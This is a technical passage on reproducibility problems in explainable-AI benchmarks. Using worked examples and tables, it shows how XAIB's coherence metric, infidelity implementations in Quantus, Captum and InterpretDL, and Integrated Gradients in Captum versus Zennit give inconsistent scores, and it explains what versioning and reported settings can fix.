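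Some combinations are invalid for less obvious reasons. For example, a classifier cannot learn from a dataset without labels, and some explainers don't return what a metric needs. Moiseev and colleagues excluded incompatible combinations by hand. They expect compatibility to be harder to manage than the computing load, and they propose automatic checks for future versions. They also suggest storing trained models, predictions and explanations for reuse. This could save a lot of time, because each metric in XAIB's template calls the explainer separately, even if another metric has just used the same explanations.

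Adding a new explainer can change the scores of existing ones. XAIB's coherence metric measures an explainer's average distance from the others. Suppose explainers A and B are 0.4 apart, so both score 0.4 (lower is better). If a user adds C, which is 0.2 from A and 0.5 from B, A's score improves to (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.30 and B's worsens to (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. A now ranks above B, although neither has changed. Scores on this metric are comparable only if they were computed with the same set of explainers.

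### Infidelity in four implementations

The same metric can also give very different numbers in different toolkits. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity, the metric that the most toolkits in their survey had implemented. Infidelity alters the input, uses the importance scores to predict the resulting change in the output, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

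Here $\Phi(f,x)$ is the vector of importance scores, $I$ is the change subtracted from the input, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution from which the test draws its changes. Lower values of the metric are better. Whoever runs the test chooses $\mu$. The online catalogue of metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes several options within this family, including adding random noise to all features and setting features to zero individually or in small groups.

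An example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 3x_1 + 3x_2$, explanation A gives the two features scores of 4 and 2, and explanation B gives them scores of 4 and 3.

| Change to the input | Infidelity of A | Infidelity of B |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time, by 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One feature at a time, by 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Both features together, by 1 | 0 | 1 |

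Larger changes multiply both scores by 10,000 without affecting the ranking. Changing both features together reverses the ranking, because A's two errors cancel out.

Le and colleagues took a single MNIST image of a handwritten digit and generated explanations for it with three explainers, including GradientShap, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. They then computed infidelity with the original authors' code and with three toolkits, all with default settings.

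| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency | Saliency's score divided by Integrated Gradients' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 | 8.3 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 | 216 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 | 1.3 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 | 5.9 |

A paper reporting 2.36 from InterpretDL would seem to have a far better explainer than one reporting 24,780 from Quantus, even though both numbers measure the same explanation of the same image.

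Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different default rules for altering the input. These rules probably differ in more than how much they change the input. If that were the only difference and the model were roughly linear, all three scores would grow by about the same factor from one implementation to another. But from the original code to Quantus, the score grew about 20,000-fold for Integrated Gradients and about 535,000-fold for Saliency.

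The order of the three explainers was the same in all four implementations, which supports the advice of Le and colleagues to compare scores only within one toolkit. However, one image and three explainers are too few to show that rankings generally stay the same when the toolkit changes. The last column also shows that the gaps between explainers differ between toolkits. Saliency looks slightly worse than Integrated Gradients with Captum, but far worse with Quantus.

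### Integrated Gradients in two implementations

Explanations can also depend on the software. Peter and colleagues compared five explainers that were available in more than one time-series framework. Their model was a convolutional network that distinguishes healthy heart recordings from ones with right bundle branch block, a disturbance in the heart's electrical conduction. Saliency, Occlusion, Feature Ablation and Deconvolution gave identical explanations across frameworks once the settings matched.

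Integrated Gradients did not. Peter and colleagues ran it in TSInterpret, which uses the Captum library, and in SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit. Both versions used a reference input of zero and 50 steps along the path to the real input.

| Comparison over 443 recordings | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation between the two explanations | −0.14 |
| Median rank correlation | −0.17 |
| Recordings with a correlation above 0.5 | 0 |
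| Overlap of the top 5% of points | 0.26 |

The overlap is the number of points that both explanations place in their top 5%, divided by the number that at least one places there. If each explanation marks 100 points, an overlap of 0.26 means they share about 41. Two random selections would share about five. So the implementations agree to some extent on the most important points, but not on how all the points in the recording rank. This could happen if one implementation kept the signs of the scores and the other dropped them, but Peter and colleagues don't identify the cause.

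The paper reports 443 test recordings, but its stated split of 3,316 recordings would leave about 332. This is unlikely to matter much, because none of the correlations exceeded 0.5.

In Peter and colleagues' example, only the Zennit version highlights the M-shaped pattern that doctors associate with the condition. That makes its explanation more plausible, but the network may have relied on something else. A better check would be to test whether the Integrated Gradients scores add up, as they should, to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its output for the reference input. An implementation that failed this check by a wide margin would contain an error or compute something other than standard Integrated Gradients.

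Peter and colleagues found a difference in one of five explainers, so they caution that their test doesn't show how common such differences are. They could compare only one metric across frameworks, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well importance scores separate relevant points from irrelevant ones. Quantus and time_interpret gave consistent values for it.

### What version numbers and reported settings repair

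Moiseev and colleagues describe a simple way results can become inconsistent. One researcher evaluates an explainer, the benchmark's developers change the evaluation code, and another researcher then evaluates a different explainer with the new code. If the benchmark has no version numbers, readers may compare the two scores without realizing that different code produced them.

XAIB uses semantic versioning, with three-number versions such as 0.4.0. The first number normally goes up when a change breaks existing code, the second when developers add features, and the third when they fix errors. The published results come from version 0.4.0, and the online documentation, XAIB (2023), has the same number, so readers can tell that it matches the results.

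In the OpenXAI paper, users choose a metric when they create the evaluator, but in the quick start they choose it when they run the evaluation. The data loader also has a different name. Code copied from the paper would fail in the version that the quick start describes. That failure is easy to notice, but a changed formula produces a new score without any warning.

Semantic version numbers mainly indicate whether old code still runs, not whether old scores remain valid. For example, XAIB's distance formula probably lacks a division. Adding it would cut the random explainer's score by more than three quarters, but developers would normally treat the change as a bug fix and raise only the third number of the version.

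The benchmark's version number also doesn't identify all the software used to produce a score. Users install SHAP and LIME separately from XAIB, and the experiments use those packages' default settings. XAIB's installation command takes the list of required packages from the current project, even if the user has installed an older version. If the bank adds its own explainer to a local copy, the version number stays the same.

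Le and colleagues recommend reporting the metric's settings along with the toolkit's version. For infidelity, the settings have to include the rule for altering the input, since the defaults differed between toolkits. A metric's name isn't enough to identify it either, because toolkits can use different names for the same metric, such as Avg-Sensitivity in Quantus and Sensitivity in Captum.

| Cause of the difference | What would reveal or repair it |
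|---|---|
| Developers changed a metric between two studies | The benchmark's version number |
| Toolkits alter the input in different ways | The full settings |
| SHAP's defaults changed | The version of the SHAP package |
| Two libraries implement Integrated Gradients differently | The library's name and version reveal it, but only a test can show which one is wrong |
| The article and the documentation give opposite directions for a metric | A check against baselines |

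Versioning cannot repair mistakes such as XAIB's reversed directions, where the article and the documentation describe the same version.

The safest way to compare a new explainer with older ones is to rerun them all in one software environment, with the same data and settings, instead of copying scores from earlier papers. This takes more computation as a benchmark grows, and it doesn't help if the shared implementation is wrong. For example, the normalisation error that Lee and colleagues found would have affected everyone who used Captum's DeepLIFT with its default settings.

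Le and colleagues therefore also encourage developers to compare their implementations with one another and with the original code. Small tests with known answers would help. For the model $f(x) = 3x_1 + 3x_2$, the input (1, 2) and a reference of zero, any correct version of Integrated Gradients must return 3 and 6. This test would catch a wrong sign or a missing factor, but not an error that occurs only in convolutional layers like those in the heart-recording network.
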